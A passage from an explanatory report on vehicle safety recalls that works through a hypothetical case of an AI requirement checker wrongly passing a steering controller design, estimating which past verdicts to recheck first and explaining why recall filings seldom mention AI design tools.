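Nobody knows how many of the 15,811 events are false alarms. Most never led to a recall, but some of these describe real faults that don't affect safety, and others may be dangers that nobody has investigated. Events from NHTSA's complaints lasted an average of 798 days, so about 1,150 would have been active at any time over the 29 years. An analyst will have to ignore most of a list that long, and may miss another defect like the faulty ignition switch. Jones and colleagues recommend having experts judge a sample of the events that didn't end in recalls. Until someone does that, a carmaker can use the program to decide what to read first, but can't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a car is sound.

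### Tracing the defect back to the checker

If an AI tool passed the defective design, it may have missed the same mistake in other products. No US recall rule specifically requires a company to look for those products. The company should start looking as soon as it suspects the tool, but it shouldn't delay the recall report while it searches.

How a company searches for other affected designs depends on why the defect was missed. If the design violated its written requirement and the checker didn't catch it, other verdicts from the same version of the checker are suspect. If the design met the requirement but the requirement was wrong, the checker's version hardly matters, and the company needs to find every design that used the same requirement or took its numbers from the same source.

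Suppose the steering controller is now on the road, and in its second winter drivers report that the steering suddenly becomes heavy with no warning light. The light had to work from −40 to +85 °C, but the test report covered only room temperature. The checker still passed the requirement. Under the supplier's plan, nobody reviewed that result because the requirement wasn't in the highest-severity group.

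According to the supplier's review records, the same model and prompt passed 8,000 requirements across five projects. Rereading them all would take more than 1,300 hours. To find out where to start, the supplier plants 50 new defects of this kind, each a test report that leaves out part of the required temperature range. The checker misses 30 of them (60%), compared with 10% of defects in general.

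As before, assume that designs fail 2% of requirements and that the checker wrongly flags 15% of the ones they meet. The share of passes that are wrong is then 0.24% for ordinary requirements, but for those with a temperature range it is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.85) ≈ 1.4%

Engineers had already judged the most severe requirements separately and would have caught 71% of the defects among them. That gives the following estimates:

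| Passes to check again | Number | Hours | Wrong passes expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest severity, with a temperature range | 80 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Lower severity, with a temperature range | 320 | 53 | 4.5 |
| Highest severity, all others | 720 | 120 | 0.5 |
| Lower severity, all others | 6,880 | 1,147 | 16 |

The supplier should start with the 80, even though the next group probably contains far more defects, because a single wrong pass among the 80 could kill someone and reading them takes less than two days. The estimate of 0.3 is too low if engineers tend to miss the same things as the tool. Within each group, the supplier should review products already on the road before those still in development.

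After the 320, engineers would find far fewer wrong passes per hour of reading. The last group probably contains the most wrong passes, but engineers would have to read for about 70 hours to find each one. The supplier could instead run a corrected checker over all 6,880 in that group and read only what it newly flags.

The engineers who do the rereading shouldn't see the old verdicts. If they detected errors at the rates in the Lunit experiment, they would find about three of the 4.5 wrong passes in the second group without the verdicts and fewer than two with them.

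The 80-ampere limit needs a different search. Suppose controllers start to fail when drivers turn the wheels against a kerb, and the laboratory finds overheated transistors. The checker was right that the circuit could carry more than 80 amperes, so the list of 8,000 passes is of little use. The supplier should instead look for requirements that relied on the small-car measurements behind the limit. If there are 12 in this project and two in other heavy-car projects, an engineer can trace and reconsider all 14 in seven hours. A person may have checked some of those designs without AI, but those designs are just as likely to be wrong.

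Either search may widen the recall. Owners complain to carmakers, so the steering supplier may have to ask carmakers for warranty data before it can tell which controllers are failing. If it sold the faulty controller to only one carmaker, a defect report by either company counts for both. If several carmakers use the controller, the supplier must report on the controller, and each carmaker must report on its own vehicles.

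The supplier should also add the defect to the set of planted defects it uses to test the checker, along with variations the tool's developers haven't seen, such as a report that omits part of the voltage range. It should then reconsider the tool's classification. If the supplier had argued that later tests would catch the checker's misses, the warning light is evidence against that.

All of this depends on knowing which version of the tool gave each verdict. A provider that changes a model without changing its name makes these records unreliable, as DeGiorgio did to GM's when he approved a changed ignition switch under the old part number. The supplier would see a cluster of wrong passes in spring one year and none the next, with nothing in the file to explain the difference.

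### Why recall filings rarely mention AI tools

The Hyundai filing has entries for the vehicles, the danger, the cause, the component and its maker, the history and the remedy, but none for the software that engineers used to design or check the component. A carmaker describes the cause as whatever makes the car malfunction, such as a cracked part or a badly tuned camera, and doesn't need to explain why its checks missed the defect. The filing's history begins with the investigation Hyundai opened in January 2025, after the design work was over.

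Even the carmaker may not know whether engineers used a language model. Hyundai's camera came from a supplier, Mobis, and a supplier's engineers can use a language model on a requirement without telling the customer. A company that does know has little reason to say so in the recall filing, because lawyers for injured drivers will read it.

*Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction*, an automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the recall as an AI incident on the grounds that the braking system is AI. Such entries concern AI in the product, not AI used to check its design, so counting them would not show how often AI design checks fail.

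Investigators usually need access to the company's files to find out why a check failed. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents to explain how GM had approved one switch and then hidden its replacement. To investigate an AI checker's failure, investigators would also need its stored verdicts and the model version.
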